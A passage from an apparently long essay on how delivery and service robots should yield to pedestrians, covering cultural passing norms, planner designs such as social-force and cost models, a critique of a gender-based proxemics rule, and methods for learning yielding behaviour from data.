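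People may also tolerate closer approaches from robots than from one another. In *Making Appearances* (Joosse, Lohse and colleagues, 2021), either a person or a robot came uncomfortably close to participants, who reacted more strongly to the person. This analysis overturned a preliminary conclusion that the same researchers had published from the experiment. If the result holds elsewhere, keeping the distance that people keep from one another would usually be enough for comfort, though perhaps not for safety.

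In all these experiments, the robot approaches people to interact with them. A passer-by may prefer a delivery robot to pass quickly, even if it briefly comes closer. Xiao and colleagues wrote in 2023 that, to their knowledge, nobody had built a social navigation model that accounted for cultural differences and tested it in more than one culture. The ACME recordings cover several countries, but people were driving or guiding the robots, so the recordings don't show how well robots adapt by themselves.

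### From a national average to a robot's setting

Like Hall's personal zone, a national average from the distance survey is impractical as a robot's minimum clearance. People passed one another in the Bordeaux corridor, which was 1.75 metres wide, but a robot that had to stay 120 centimetres away from people could not have passed anyone there.

People within each country also differ a lot. In Eresha and colleagues' first experiment, the German average was 20 centimetres greater than the Arab one, but distances within each group typically varied by 20 to 26 centimetres either side of the average. If the distances followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Arab participant would stand farther away than a randomly chosen German more than a quarter of the time. A robot that assigned distances by nationality would therefore often choose the wrong distance for an individual, even if it knew everyone's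 nationality.

People in a building may not follow the customs of the country around it. Moussaïd and colleagues warn that crowds with different side preferences could move less efficiently at international sports events, and the same problem could arise in an airport, where a robot might meet passengers from Tokyo at one gate and from Madrid at the next. The robot would do better to join whichever lane people have already formed than to follow local custom.

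The effect of the type of place can also be mistaken for a cultural difference. Marpally and colleagues found that walking speeds varied more between their sites than between wide and narrow parts of the same site, and they attribute this to culture and the general character of each location. But one of the sites is a Japanese science museum, where visitors stroll and stop at exhibits, so their slow pace is probably due more to the museum setting than to Japanese culture.

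Settings that suit one robot may not suit another. Joosse and colleagues review research in which people preferred a robot to approach at 0.25 or 0.4 metres per second rather than 1, although people walk at about 1.3. They also cite an experiment in which a taller robot made people less comfortable, but that robot also had a humanoid body, so height may not have been the cause. People can fail to see a small robot. In Singapore, operators driving a robot dog at most 40 centimetres high played the warning "Attention, robot here" in a wider range of conditions than operators in Spain, whose robot was 1.33 metres tall. Marpally and colleagues think the robot dog's size may explain the difference.

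### Local settings or one cautious setting

The best argument for local settings is that an encounter is too short for a robot to learn much about the person it meets. A robot travelling at 0.8 metres per second and a pedestrian walking towards it at 1.2 metres per second close a gap of 4 metres in two seconds. The robot has to assume which way the pedestrian will go, and local custom is a better basis for that than a random guess. If the robot starts on the wrong side, every person it meets in a busy corridor may have to adjust their path.

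Alternatively, a robot can use one cautious setting everywhere and adjust to each person's movements. This avoids assuming that people follow their national norm, and the manufacturer has only one version to test. It also fits the finding that anxiety about robots mattered more than culture. The robot can give more room to someone who slows down or edges away, even though it can't measure a stranger's anxiety.

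A larger distance is a cautious choice wherever there is room, so a robot can use the same generous clearance in every country and reduce it only when the space requires. But neither side of a corridor is the more cautious choice, and a robot that stays in the middle until the other person chooses blocks both sides. The robot therefore has to follow local practice on which side to pass, at least as a starting point.

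Moving early gives the robot more time to correct a wrong guess about which side to pass on. *Look Further* (2026) describes a robot for residential buildings that starts moving aside from 8 metres away. At the speeds above, that gives a pedestrian about four seconds to see which side it has taken. If she has already committed to the same side, the robot should switch.

A robot should not touch people just because they tolerate touch from each other. A bump from a delivery robot weighing as much as an adult is different from a gentle bump from a shoulder. How readily the robot stops may need local adjustment, though. On the Israeli pavement, a robot that treated every close approach as an imminent collision would probably keep halting in people's way, as the airport robot did. It could instead slow down, hold a steady line, and stop only if contact looked likely.

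Robots with regular users can also adapt to those users. *S.E.A.G.R* (2026), which presents a greeting robot with cultural settings, describes an earlier project, CARESSES, that adapted a robot's speech and gestures to the cultural background of the older people it helped. A care home can ask residents what they prefer. A delivery robot shouldn't try to adapt in this way, because it would have to guess a passer-by's background from her clothes or skin colour.

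A direct test would be to run the same robot in two countries, using both countries' settings in each. If people had fewer conflicts and complaints under their own country's settings, manufacturers would have a reason to maintain separate versions. If a person's movements were a better guide than the country's settings, one version with a switch for passing on the left or right would be enough.

### Setting up a robot at a new site

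Before the robot arrives, an observer should record which way people step when they meet head-on at each corridor, doorway and narrow stretch of pavement. With 100 encounters, chance could easily produce a split narrower than about 60:40. The observer should count on several days, because people in a stream follow those in front, and ten people stepping the same way may reflect one person's decision. *PopNavShift* (2026) cites research in which time pressure affected how fast people crossed and what gaps they accepted, so the count should include both rush hour and quiet periods.

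The observer should also note how much room people leave one another, where queues form and who waits at the lift doors. Filming from above makes gaps easier to measure but records people who haven't agreed to it. Some of the institutions behind ACME had privacy rules that allowed unaltered images, while others required blurred faces or the masking of whole bodies. A site that can't film within its own privacy rules can have someone estimate the gaps by counting floor tiles and record them by hand.

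These observations then supply the starting values.

| Setting | Starting value | Sign that it needs changing |
|---|---|---|
| Passing side | The side most people take; no fixed side if fewer than 60% agree | Robot and pedestrian keep stepping the same way |
| Clearance | The gap people usually leave at that spot, plus the robot's positioning error, and never less than someone with a mobility aid needs | People turn sideways, step back or leave the pavement |
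| Speed near people | No faster than people walk there | People stop, hurry or jump aside |
| Queues | Go round the end | People leave the queue to let the robot through |

The 60 per cent threshold is a judgement, and a site with more observations could use a lower one. Where people keep to no fixed side, the robot should move early to whichever side has more room.

The next step is to test these values with people who differ in ways that affect the encounter. At a hospital, participants should include wheelchair users, people with canes, older patients, parents with pushchairs, night staff and visitors who don't speak the local language. A trial with the robotics team and its friends would miss most of them. A staff member should stay close enough to stop the robot, and participants should know they can stop it too.

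Alternating between two settings helps, for example using one clearance in the morning and another in the afternoon, then swapping them the next day. Otherwise, an improvement may only mean that people have got used to the robot. Half of the participants in Eresha and colleagues' study didn't notice a difference of 20 centimetres, so asking people which distance they prefer isn't enough. The team should also record who stopped, stepped aside or had to turn back, and ask about the whole encounter, since an odd noise may bother people more than the distance does.

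The values then need revising and continued checking, because a new entrance, a change in visiting hours or an epidemic can alter how people walk. Software with an adjustable style would make this easier. *SoGuDiff* (2026), for instance, has four adjustable axes based on social conventions. But somebody at the site should be responsible for the settings and record what they changed and why.

### Customs that rank people

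A robot that learns from local behaviour may learn unjust customs. In parts of India, people from castes treated as untouchable historically had to keep a set distance from those ranked above them, or get off the road as they approached. Records of who made way for whom would have been very consistent, and a robot that copied the pattern would have been enforcing caste.

One way to tell such customs apart is to ask whether the rule would stay the same if the two people swapped places. Keeping to the right and letting people out of a lift before getting in both pass this test. A rule that women wait for men fails, because swapping the two changes who has to wait. In Moussaïd and colleagues' account, a passing side works because either side would do equally well. A custom that ranks people also avoids collisions, but by making the same people give way every time.

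A robot should copy conventions about places and movement, but not those that depend on a person's sex, caste or status. The observer can help by recording which side people took and how much room they left, but not whether they appeared to have any of these traits. This isn't enough by itself, since people may leave smaller gaps in a corridor used mainly by porters because porters are used to squeezing past consultants. The trial should also check that the resulting settings don't leave some people with less room or longer waits.

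The objection is that a foreign company should not overrule local manners, and that a robot that ignores them may offend people. This has some force when the custom concerns comfort. In the distance survey, men and women differed especially widely in how far they preferred to stay from strangers in several countries, including Switzerland, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and India. But a robot can respect a wish for more room by giving more room to everyone, as far as the space allows, without working out who is a woman. In a women-only ward or railway carriage, it can follow the rule for that place without classifying anyone it meets.

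Local law may settle the question. India's constitution abolishes untouchability and forbids caste restrictions on the use of public roads, so a robot that deferred by caste would be following a custom the country has rejected. Where the law permits or requires ranking people, a company can still refuse to automate the ranking or, if refusing would be illegal, keep its robots out of those places.

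Deference to elders is a harder case because, although it fails the swapping test, most people who give way when young will eventually receive the same courtesy, which is not true of sex or caste. The robot needs no setting for this, however. If it waits to one side of a doorway for a student and an old man, the student can wave him through if that is the custom they share.

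## Writing the yielding rule into the robot's planner

A clearance or a passing side affects the robot's motion only if the planner has a rule for applying it. Pacchierotti, Christensen and Jensfelt tested an early example in *Evaluation of Passing Distance for Social Robots* (2006). Their robot followed three rules in a corridor. When a person came within a set distance, it moved to its right to show that it had detected her. It kept as far to the right as the corridor allowed while they passed. It returned to its course only after she had gone by.

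The set distance was 6 metres, and the robot travelled at 0.6 metres per second. If someone walks towards it at 1.2 metres per second, they meet after 3.3 seconds, so the robot has 2 metres to finish moving over. Ten people tried it in a corridor 2.5 metres wide, with side gaps of 20, 30 and 40 centimetres. The widest gap got the best average comfort score, 4.25 out of 5. The researchers took this as a sign that people want robots to stay out of their intimate zone. But Hall's intimate zone extends to about 45 centimetres, so all three gaps were inside it, and the study can't show what happens beyond it.

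Some participants moved over on their own, leaving the robot enough room that it barely changed course. A few people felt ignored, and one complained that the robot was "just going its way". A robot can avoid this by making a small sideways move even when it has enough room.

Later planners replaced much of this scheme. Reacting at a fixed distance of 6 metres gives a jogger half as much warning as a walker, so many planners now react when they predict a collision. Some choose which side to pass on in each encounter, and most can handle several people at once. The three corridor rules also don't cover who goes first, so a robot can't use them to decide whether to yield at a doorway.

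### A cost for coming close

Many planners add up a cost for each candidate path and choose the path with the lowest total. To keep the robot away from people, the designer adds a cost around each person that is highest where the person stands and falls with distance. A common formula is A × exp(−d² / 2σ²), where d is the distance from the person, A is the highest cost and σ sets how widely the cost spreads.

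Suppose A is 10 points and σ is 0.6 metres. If the planner counts only the closest moment, the penalty is 6.1 points for passing at 0.6 metres and 1.4 points for passing at 1.2 metres. If each second of delay adds one point, the robot will take a detour of up to 4.7 seconds to pass at the greater distance.

This method nearly always produces a path, even through a crowd, because no position near a person is forbidden. For the same reason, it guarantees nothing about any one encounter. If the operator doubles the penalty for delay at lunchtime, the robot will accept a detour of at most 2.4 seconds, so it will pass closer to people even though the part of the program that deals with them hasn't changed.

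A badly chosen objective can even favour a robot that never yields. In *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) tuned a robot in simulation by adding a comfort score to a speed score, each between 0 and 1. The comfort score depended on how close the robot and pedestrian came to colliding, measured in seconds at their current closing speed. One of their planners reached a total of 1.18. By their formulas, a robot that never slowed down would match that total even if it came within 0.2 seconds of hitting the pedestrian. The researchers anticipated this and discarded any settings that scored below a fixed limit on either measure.

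### Forces that push the robot aside

The social force model began as a description of how pedestrians move in crowds. It treats a person as if her destination pulled her forward and everyone nearby pushed her away. Her acceleration is (v₀ − v) / τ plus the sum of the pushes, where v is her current velocity, v₀ is her preferred velocity and τ is the time she takes to return to it. In the original version, each push has strength A × exp(−d / B), so it fades with distance d at a rate set by B.

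In *Towards a socially acceptable collision avoidance for a mobile robot*, Shiomi, Zanlungo and colleagues base the push on how close the two will come if both keep their present velocity. Two people walking side by side therefore hardly push each other, while two on a collision course push each other even when far apart. With the team's fitted value of B, a predicted miss of 2 metres produces only about 15 per cent of the push of a predicted direct hit. The push also grows as the time to closest approach shrinks.

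To fit the model, the team had 14 people walk repeatedly towards a robot that never gave way, and recorded how they avoided it. They then programmed the robot to avoid people the same way. The robot accelerated slowly and couldn't sidestep, so they had to make A and B one and a half times larger for it to move similarly.

They compared this force-based robot in a shopping mall with one that took the most efficient path it predicted to be free of collisions, running each for two hours. With the efficient planner, 6 of the 168 people who came within 5 metres made a sudden move, such as jumping aside. With the force model, none of 160 did, a difference that chance would produce about 3 times in 100. The efficient planner never caused a collision, but in one clip a group parted to let the robot through while it still had plenty of time to turn. Eight laser scanners installed in the mall tracked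 pedestrians for the force-based robot, and a delivery robot on a pavement would not have that help.

A force model has no rule about who goes first. Each person adds a push, and the pushes can cancel out or send the robot the wrong way. In *SHINE* (Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues, 2024), a person walked towards the side on which a force-based robot was trying to pass him. The robot kept trying to pass on that side, and he forced it well off its route. In the paper's simulated corridor with 12 pedestrians, a robot using a basic force model collided in 26 per cent of 50 runs.

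When a person walks straight at the robot, the push points straight back, so it doesn't favor left or right. *Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers* (Cathcart, Santos and colleagues, 2022) presents a planner that forces a choice. It stores the robot's preference as a number z, positive for left, negative for right and zero for neither. In a head-on meeting, z changes at the rate −dz + u × tanh(αz), where d and α are constants. The first term pulls z back to zero, while the second amplifies any slight preference. The multiplier u rises as the person gets closer. Once u exceeds d/α, zero becomes unstable, so even a slight preference grows and the robot has to turn one way or the other.

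The researchers proved that this happens even if the person ignores the robot. But their robot moves at a constant speed, so it can yield only by steering. That may work in an open hall, but a doorway has only one gap, so choosing a side doesn't help there.

Jafari, Nguyen and Liu instead proved that the speed of their force-based robots always stays within a limit. The proof assumes that each pedestrian can add only a limited amount of energy, as the model defines it, to the encounter. It rules out a robot that keeps speeding up in response to a crowd, but not one that makes everybody wait. In their experiments, people found both force-based planners less comfortable than a robot driven by remote control, possibly because the remote-controlled robot moved more smoothly.

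A force can depend on time instead of distance. Jafari, Tsai and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot*, compared the two in 200 trials with ten young men, who each walked down a hall towards a robot with a top speed of 2 metres per second. With the time-based forces, the robot slowed earlier and left more time before a possible collision. But it nearly stopped just before reaching the person, and some participants took this for hesitation and felt less comfortable.

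The formula explains the near-stop. As the time to collision falls from 2.5 seconds to 1.5, the push becomes about 150 times stronger. If we ignore the walls, the robot's target speed drops from almost 2 metres per second to 0.7 over the same interval, and is close to zero at 1.25 seconds. A gentler curve would spread the slowing over a longer stretch, so people might see that the robot is making way for them.

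### Limits the robot may not cross

A hard constraint rules out any path that violates it, however much time the path would save. The usual one treats the robot and the person as circles and requires the distance between their centres to be at least the sum of the two radii plus a clearance d. In SHINE, d is zero, so the circles may touch but not overlap. The planner still collided in 2 per cent of the simulated runs. Such a constraint applies to where the planner expects people to be, so it can fail when the forecast is wrong.

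No robot can guarantee that it will never be closer than d to anyone, because a person can walk up to it while it is standing still. A designer can instead require that the robot never moves in a way that brings the gap below d, which depends on braking early enough. Shiomi and colleagues' robot could travel at 0.75 metres per second and brake at 0.6 metres per second squared, with a delay of up to 0.2 seconds, so it needed about 1.45 seconds and 0.6 metres to stop. Someone walking towards it at 1.2 metres per second would cover 1.7 metres in that time. To be stationary before the gap shrinks to d, the robot has to start braking when that person is about 2.3 metres further away than d.

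If the hard limit d is too large, the robot will freeze in a narrow corridor. It is better to keep d small, perhaps 20 centimetres where people have room to move, and to add a penalty for passing closer than the designer would prefer. Shiomi and colleagues similarly used the force model to steer and added a separate check that covered the next 1.5 seconds and could override an unsafe command.

At a bottleneck, the useful constraint is that the robot must not enter while someone is inside, or if someone will arrive before it can get out. This rule fails if the robot can't see the far end, and it leaves the robot waiting indefinitely if people keep coming.

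### Rules in order of priority

A designer can also rank the rules and have the planner compare paths one rule at a time. For a delivery robot, the list might run like this:

1. Do not hit anyone.
2. Do not enter an occupied bottleneck.
3. Do not make a person stop, back up or change pace.
4. Keep the preferred clearance.
5. Arrive on time.

The planner first discards every path that does worse than another on rule 1, then compares the remaining paths on rule 2, and so on. Suppose one path saves a minute but forces a wheelchair user to back up. The robot will never take that path if any alternative does no worse on the first two rules, because punctuality only breaks ties. A planner that combined the rules into one weighted score might take it if the operator had given lateness a high weight.

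Researchers on self-driving cars have formalised such lists as "rulebooks". Each rule has a measure of how badly a path breaks it, and the rulebook ranks the rules, though it can leave two unranked where neither should always win. Lanes and signals make a breach fairly easy to define on roads, but a pavement robot's designer has to decide what counts as making someone change pace, since people vary their pace anyway.

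One drawback of strict ranking is that a robot would wait ten minutes to avoid passing someone one centimetre too close. Tolerances fix most of this, for example by treating any clearance within 5 centimetres of the target as good enough.

Temporal logic adds words about time, such as "always", "until" and "eventually", and defines them exactly, so that software can check rules that use them. A doorway rule might be "always, if a person is in the doorway, the robot is outside it". A second might require the robot to get through within 60 seconds of arriving. A checking program can search a model of the robot and its surroundings for a sequence of events that breaks either rule. It would soon find one here, because no planner can satisfy both rules if people keep coming. The designer then has to drop the deadline or give the robot another way out. The duty to yield in Texas and Florida has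 no deadline for the robot, so the first rule has to take priority there.

A proof of this kind covers only the behavior included in the model, so it doesn't cover someone stopping halfway through a door to answer a phone unless the model includes that.

### Who reaches the crossing first

The simplest rule for crossing paths gives priority to whoever will arrive first. Suppose a robot and a walker are each 4 metres from the patch of floor where their paths cross, and the robot, moving at 1.0 metre per second, will arrive in 4.0 seconds. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second arrives in 2.9 seconds and goes first. Someone walking at 0.8 metres per second takes 5.0 seconds, so the robot goes first. But a robot 73 centimetres long doesn't clear a path half a metre wide until 5.2 seconds, so it is still in the walker's way when she arrives.

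This rule therefore disadvantages slow walkers, and SHINE can produce the same pattern. The planner generates several routes that differ in how they pass each person, such as in front or behind. A neural network trained on recordings of pedestrians then estimates which route a person would choose. In one filmed encounter, two people crossed the robot's path at once, and it passed behind the fast one and in front of the slow one. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues write that this did not disturb the slow walker. They may be right, because passing in front of someone does no harm if the robot is gone before she arrives.

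SHINE doesn't simply follow the arrival-time rule, however. When five people walked around a room with the robot, it passed behind them in 67 per cent of the encounters that weren't head-on, compared with 40 per cent for a similar planner that favoured speed. But these averages don't show whom the robot passed in front of in the remaining third. If they were mostly slow walkers, the planner could yield more often overall and still keep inconveniencing the same people.

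A better rule depends on whether the person will have to change her pace. The robot may go first only if it will be clear of the crossing at least 1.5 seconds before she reaches it. Otherwise it lets her cross first, even if it would have arrived before her. The table shows how both rules work in the same encounter, assuming the person has to walk 0.85 metres to clear the path of a robot 55 centimetres wide.

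| Walking speed | Reaches the crossing | Arrival-time rule | Corrected rule | Robot's delay under the corrected rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 m/s | 2.9 s | Person first | Person first | None |
| 0.8 m/s | 5.0 s | Robot first, blocking her | Person first | 2.1 s |
| 0.6 m/s | 6.7 s | Robot first, 1.4 s to spare | Person first | 4.1 s |
| 0.5 m/s | 8.0 s | Robot first, 2.8 s to spare | Robot first | None |

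The correction delays the robot by at most about four seconds when it meets one person on foot. For the walker at 0.8 metres per second, the robot only has to slow to about 0.65 metres per second. Someone travelling at the walker's speed in a wheelchair 1.2 metres long takes longer to clear the crossing, which raises the delay from 2.1 to 3.2 seconds. The 1.5-second margin is a judgement. A larger one would better protect a slow walker who speeds up after the robot has committed itself, but the robot would wait more often.

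The planner also has to stick to its decision. It recalculates many times a second, and small errors in the person's measured speed could make it switch between going and waiting. SHINE reduces switching by scoring the kind of route it chose last time more favorably. A yielding robot can use a simpler rule and, once it has slowed for someone, keep yielding until they have crossed or clearly stopped to let it through.

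### How a courtesy rule kept women at a distance

The planner that Hurtado and colleagues criticised for keeping robots further from women shows what can go wrong when a designer writes a social assumption into the rules. *Learning Proxemics for Personalized Human-Robot Social Interaction* (Patompak, Jeong and colleagues, 2019) describes this planner, which was meant to let a robot approach and interact with people without entering their private space. It used fuzzy rules, which let a person belong partly to two categories, such as "acquaintance" and "stranger". The rules assigned each person one of four zones based on gender, how near she was and how well she knew the robot. The planner then used the zone to calculate a hill-shaped penalty around her.

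| How well the person knows the robot | Zone for a man | Zone for a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Near personal | Far personal |
| Acquaintance | Far personal | Social if near, public if far |
| Stranger | Social if near, public if far | Social if near, public if far |

Men and women who are strangers to the robot get the same zone, so gender makes no difference for most passers-by. But a woman who knows the robot well gets the same zone as a man who is only an acquaintance, and a woman who is an acquaintance gets the same zone as a male stranger. The difference therefore affects regular users, who have the most reason to want the robot close.

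Feedback can't close the gap because the learning program uses people's answers only to move the boundaries between "familiar", "acquaintance" and "stranger", and no row of the table gives a woman the near personal zone.

Hurtado and colleagues consider robots that keep different distances from men and women in three settings. They see no benefit for a robot cleaning a shopping mall. A guide robot that stays further from women may lose contact with them on the way. In an emergency department, where staff work close together, a robot that approaches men and women differently would seem odd and have little use.

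It is unclear how much further the robot stayed from women, because the published settings give both personal zones the same central value, which may be a misprint. Patompak and colleagues also had to give the robot each person's gender and relationship in advance. They tested the real robot on only five people, too few to show whether women wanted the extra distance.

The assumption is visible, so it is easy to fix. Deleting gender from the inputs and using the men's column for everyone leaves strangers with the same zones as before. The learning program should also be able to adjust the distance itself, so that anyone who wants more room can get it. Designers should set how much room the robot leaves when passing someone separately from how close it comes when someone has asked for its help.

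### A specification for one doorway

Suppose a hospital delivery robot regularly passes through one doorway between a corridor and a ward. It moves at 0.8 metres per second and needs 4 seconds to get from its waiting place to the far side. With the 1.5-second margin, it needs 5.5 seconds in which nobody reaches the door. The robot must never come into contact with a person, and the rules below apply within that limit.

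| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Yield if anyone is in the doorway, or will reach it less than 1.5 seconds after the robot could be clear |
| Distance | Wait beside the opening, leaving a space 1.5 metres square in front of it, and back up 10 centimetres to show that the robot is waiting |
| Offered turn | Go if the person stops at least a metre from the door for two seconds, but stop again if she moves towards it |
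| Time limit | After 30 seconds, ask once, politely, for a turn |
| Exception | On an emergency trip that a clinician has declared, signal and go ahead of anyone more than 4 metres from the door, except a stretcher team or someone running |
| Fallback | If nobody gives way within 15 seconds of the request, take another route or call staff |

The clear space is large enough for a skilled wheelchair user to turn round in. The exception may delay someone walking at 1.4 metres per second by about a second.

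The time limit should suit the traffic. If 60 people pass each minute and nobody lets the robot go first, it will wait about four minutes on average for a 5.5-second gap, so it would call staff on most trips. In traffic that heavy, the hospital should send the robot at a quieter time or through another door.

To apply the trigger to someone walking at 1.4 metres per second, the robot has to see nearly 8 metres beyond the doorway. If a closed door or a corner hides that space, the robot should creep forward slowly enough to stop at once. If someone appears ahead, it should back out to its waiting place. If the person is behind it, it should continue through and move away from the doorway on the far side.

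Two robots with this specification could wait for each other until both called for help, much as Thomas's two robots sometimes both backed away from the same door. The hospital therefore also needs a rule that when two robots meet, the one leaving the ward goes first.

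## Learning when to yield from data

Somebody had to choose every number in the hospital's doorway specification, from the 1.5-second margin to the 30-second time limit. A designer can instead give the planner examples or scores from which it learns when to wait. This is appealing when nobody could write down all the rules, but the robot's behavior then depends on who supplied the examples or set the scores.

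*Trajectory Learning with Graph Representations for Social Robot Navigation* (Kartal, Kilic and colleagues, 2026) describes the main trade-off between learning by trial and error and learning from recordings. Trial and error needs a scoring formula, which reduces social behaviour to a few fixed criteria. A planner that copies recordings can pick up patterns nobody wrote down, but it often misses how people react to one another, and its small errors accumulate.

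| Method | Where the norm enters | Whose behaviour or judgement it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations | The recorded movements | The people who drove the robot, or who walked |
| Inferring a cost | The recorded movements, and what the designer lets the cost depend on | The same people, and the designer |
| Trial and error with a reward | The reward formula and the simulated pedestrians | The designer |
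| Learning from preferences | Choices between possible paths | The people who judge the paths |
| Asking a vision-language model | The model's training data and the wording of the question | Mostly strangers whose text and pictures trained the model |

### Copying demonstrations

Demonstration data are recordings of people walking, or of people driving robots, from which a robot learns to move. The simplest way to use them is behaviour cloning. For each recorded moment, the planner outputs a speed and a turn, and the training program compares these with what the person did. The program then adjusts the planner slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times.

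In *Ratatouille*, Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2025) collected 11 hours of driving on a university campus, mostly when classes were changing and 5 to 30 people were near the robot. A planner trained with basic cloning succeeded in 28 per cent of simulated runs. After the team changed the training method, without adding recordings, it succeeded in 98 per cent. But the simulated people also steered around the robot, so a run could succeed because they had made way for it.

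The robot followed a set path by itself in 73 per cent of the data, and the driver took over for the rest. Only about three of the 11 hours therefore show a person deciding how to get past other people. Han and colleagues point out that a planner could match these data fairly well while ignoring pedestrians. They partly countered this by giving the planner less capacity to represent the path than the people.

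They also doubled their data by adding a mirror image of every scene, which was one of the most useful changes. But if the driver always passed people on the right, the mirrored scenes show the driver always passing on the left, so the planner can't learn the local passing side. Someone would have to add that as a rule.

Demonstrators also differ in how they drive. *Socially Compliant Navigation Dataset (SCAND)* (2022) presents 8.7 hours of recordings of people driving two kinds of robot for 25 miles. A neural network trained on the recordings could classify them by driver, so the data contained more than one style of "socially compliant" driving. In trials of two encounters, participants still found a planner trained to imitate these drivers safer and more considerate than a standard one.

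Averaging the behaviour of two good drivers can produce something worse than either. Suppose one driver stops at a doorway when somebody is coming, and another goes through at 0.8 metres per second. If the planner has no way to distinguish the two drivers, the speed with the smallest average squared error is 0.4 metres per second, so the robot creeps into the doorway. The Ratatouille planner chooses left, straight or right before it chooses a speed, which prevents it from averaging a left turn with a right one. It could still average stopping with driving on, because both count as "straight".

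### Inferring a cost from observed movement

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the costs that would make the recorded movements sensible, then plans with them. The program starts with a guess at the cost of being in each spot and works out which paths a planner would take. It then lowers the cost of spots where people went more often than the planner and raises the cost of spots where they went less often. A common version assumes that the probability of a path is proportional to exp(−cost), so a path whose cost is two points lower is about 7.4 times as likely.

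Kathuria, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a planner on 15 human expert demonstrations in which a robot and a person approached a bottleneck in a simulated building from opposite sides. They marked the places where the robot had stood still for at least three seconds, so that the planner would learn to pause there. The planner learned to wait for the person and avoid a deadlock, although nobody had written a rule for yielding.

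Learning from demonstrations is difficult because many cost functions can explain the same behaviour. An expert who waits beside a door may be keeping away from someone coming through or keeping the doorway clear. Both explanations fit if everyone in the demonstrations is on foot. But a robot that has learned only to keep its distance might stop where a wheelchair user needs space to turn.

Engineers also use this method on recordings of pedestrians. The robot then inherits the way those pedestrians treated one another, including whom they avoided.

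### Rewarding the robot for following a rule

In reinforcement learning, the robot tries out movements, usually in simulation, and gets points for good results. *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering* (2026) uses this method to teach an already trained planner a local custom. The robot earns a reward for reaching its destination without a collision and loses 0.25 points if it breaks the rule in force, either to keep left or to keep right of pedestrians. Because the norm is written into the reward formula, a designer can read it and change it for another country.

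Chu (2017), in *New robot rolls with the rules of pedestrian conduct*, describes an MIT robot whose designers rewarded it in simulation for passing on the right and penalised it for passing on the left. The robot then drove through a busy campus building at 1.2 metres per second for 20 minutes at a time. It generally kept right but sometimes passed people on the left, which can happen when the rule is a penalty rather than a hard limit.

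A planner trained in simulation also has to handle real sensor readings. In *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026) point out that a sensor near the floor mostly detects legs, so they built a simulator in which pedestrians have a realistic gait. They trained a planner there with reinforcement learning, and it worked on a small real robot without further training. A wheelchair user's legs don't stride, so the sensor readings may be unlike any the planner was trained on.

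A robot can learn to yield even when its reward has no explicit term for yielding. In *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026), a reward for respecting personal space led the robot to pass more widely and yield earlier. A personal-space zone of the same size in every direction worked better than one that depended on which way the person was facing. The paper attributes this to smoother feedback during training. Because this finding is about what planners learn easily, people may still prefer more room in front of them.

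The main weakness of this approach is the simulated pedestrians. *RANGER* (2026) trains a planner that got through a narrow corridor while staying at least 0.53 metres from everyone. But *RANGER* also reports that its simulated people don't fully respond to the robot, which limits the planner's practice at mutual yielding. The robot can't learn to recognise an offered turn if simulated people never give way, and the window cleaner in England needed the delivery robot to do exactly that. If they always dodge, the robot can learn that pushing through has no penalty.

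When one simple rule covers most encounters, learning may add little. *Look Further* uses a hand-written rule for its robot's early move to the side so that the robot reacts consistently and predictably. In a straight hallway, the study's 42 participants rated this robot safer, smoother and more polite than one that stopped, slowed or swerved at close range. At a blind corner, participants disagreed about which behaviour they liked, and none was clearly preferred. Learning might be reasonable there, although somebody would still have to decide whose preferences the robot should follow.

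### Learning from people's preferences

A person may be better at recognising a good path than at driving one. In *CHOP*, Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2026) note that recorded driving can contain joystick noise, delays and the driver's own bias. They took still images from the SCAND recordings and drew four possible paths on each. One was the path the robot had taken, two were that path rotated to the left and right, and the last followed an annotator's hint about which side was better. Eight annotators compared the paths in pairs and picked the safer or more appropriate one from each pair.

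The training program uses these choices to give each path a score. It assumes that people prefer path A to path B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))), where a and b are the two scores. If A scores one point higher than B, people should choose A about 73 per cent of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88 per cent. The program adjusts the scores until they fit the recorded choices, then trains the planner to propose paths that score well.

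On a real four-legged robot, this cut collisions and human interventions by 80 per cent compared with a planner trained on the original driving. Copying the annotators' favourite path cut them by 46 per cent. These are large improvements in avoiding obstacles, but they don't show that the robot yields better.

The paths shown to annotators were poorly suited to teaching a robot to wait. If the driver had kept moving, the alternatives mostly changed the direction or length of that movement. Annotators who thought the robot should stop could mark both paths as bad, but the team left those answers out of the training data.

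The annotators agreed 79 per cent of the time and together produced more than 1.1 million comparisons. These come from 187,920 scenes, about six for every second of SCAND driving, so many of the scenes must be nearly identical. The comparisons also leave out the views of the people in the pictures. An annotator looking at a still image may think a path leaves enough room, while the woman with the walker who was there may have had to stop.

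### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes pictures and text and answers in words, so a robot can send it a camera image and ask what to do. Recent systems give the model a limited role. In *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026), a conventional planner first finds several paths that avoid obstacles, and the model picks the most polite one, for instance one that doesn't pass between a photographer and the people posing. In *G2-Nav*, Liao, Lan and colleagues (2026) use the model to assess the people and the ground around the robot, then turn those assessments into a map of how strongly the planner should avoid each area. Both teams tested their systems on real robots.

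Limiting the model in this way makes a collision less likely, but the model still determines which path counts as polite. Its standard of politeness comes from text and pictures made by people who mostly weren't thinking about robots, and it is hard to trace which sources shaped a given answer.

The wording of the question matters too. In *Probing Prompt Design for Socially Compliant Robot Navigation with Vision Language Models*, Xiao and Yamasaki (2026) asked models what a robot should do in 60 test images. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave the expected action for 30 images when told only that it was a navigation assistant, and for 38 when also told to explain its reasoning and compete against humans. That difference could be due to chance. A much smaller model did worse when told to compete against humans, dropping from 27 right with no added instructions to 16.

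Four annotators wrote the expected answers for these images, so the scoring reflects their judgment of what the robot should do. In one example, a person is crossing directly in front of the robot, and the expected answer is to turn right. A model whose answer was to stop and let the person cross would have been marked wrong.

### Unequal treatment in human data

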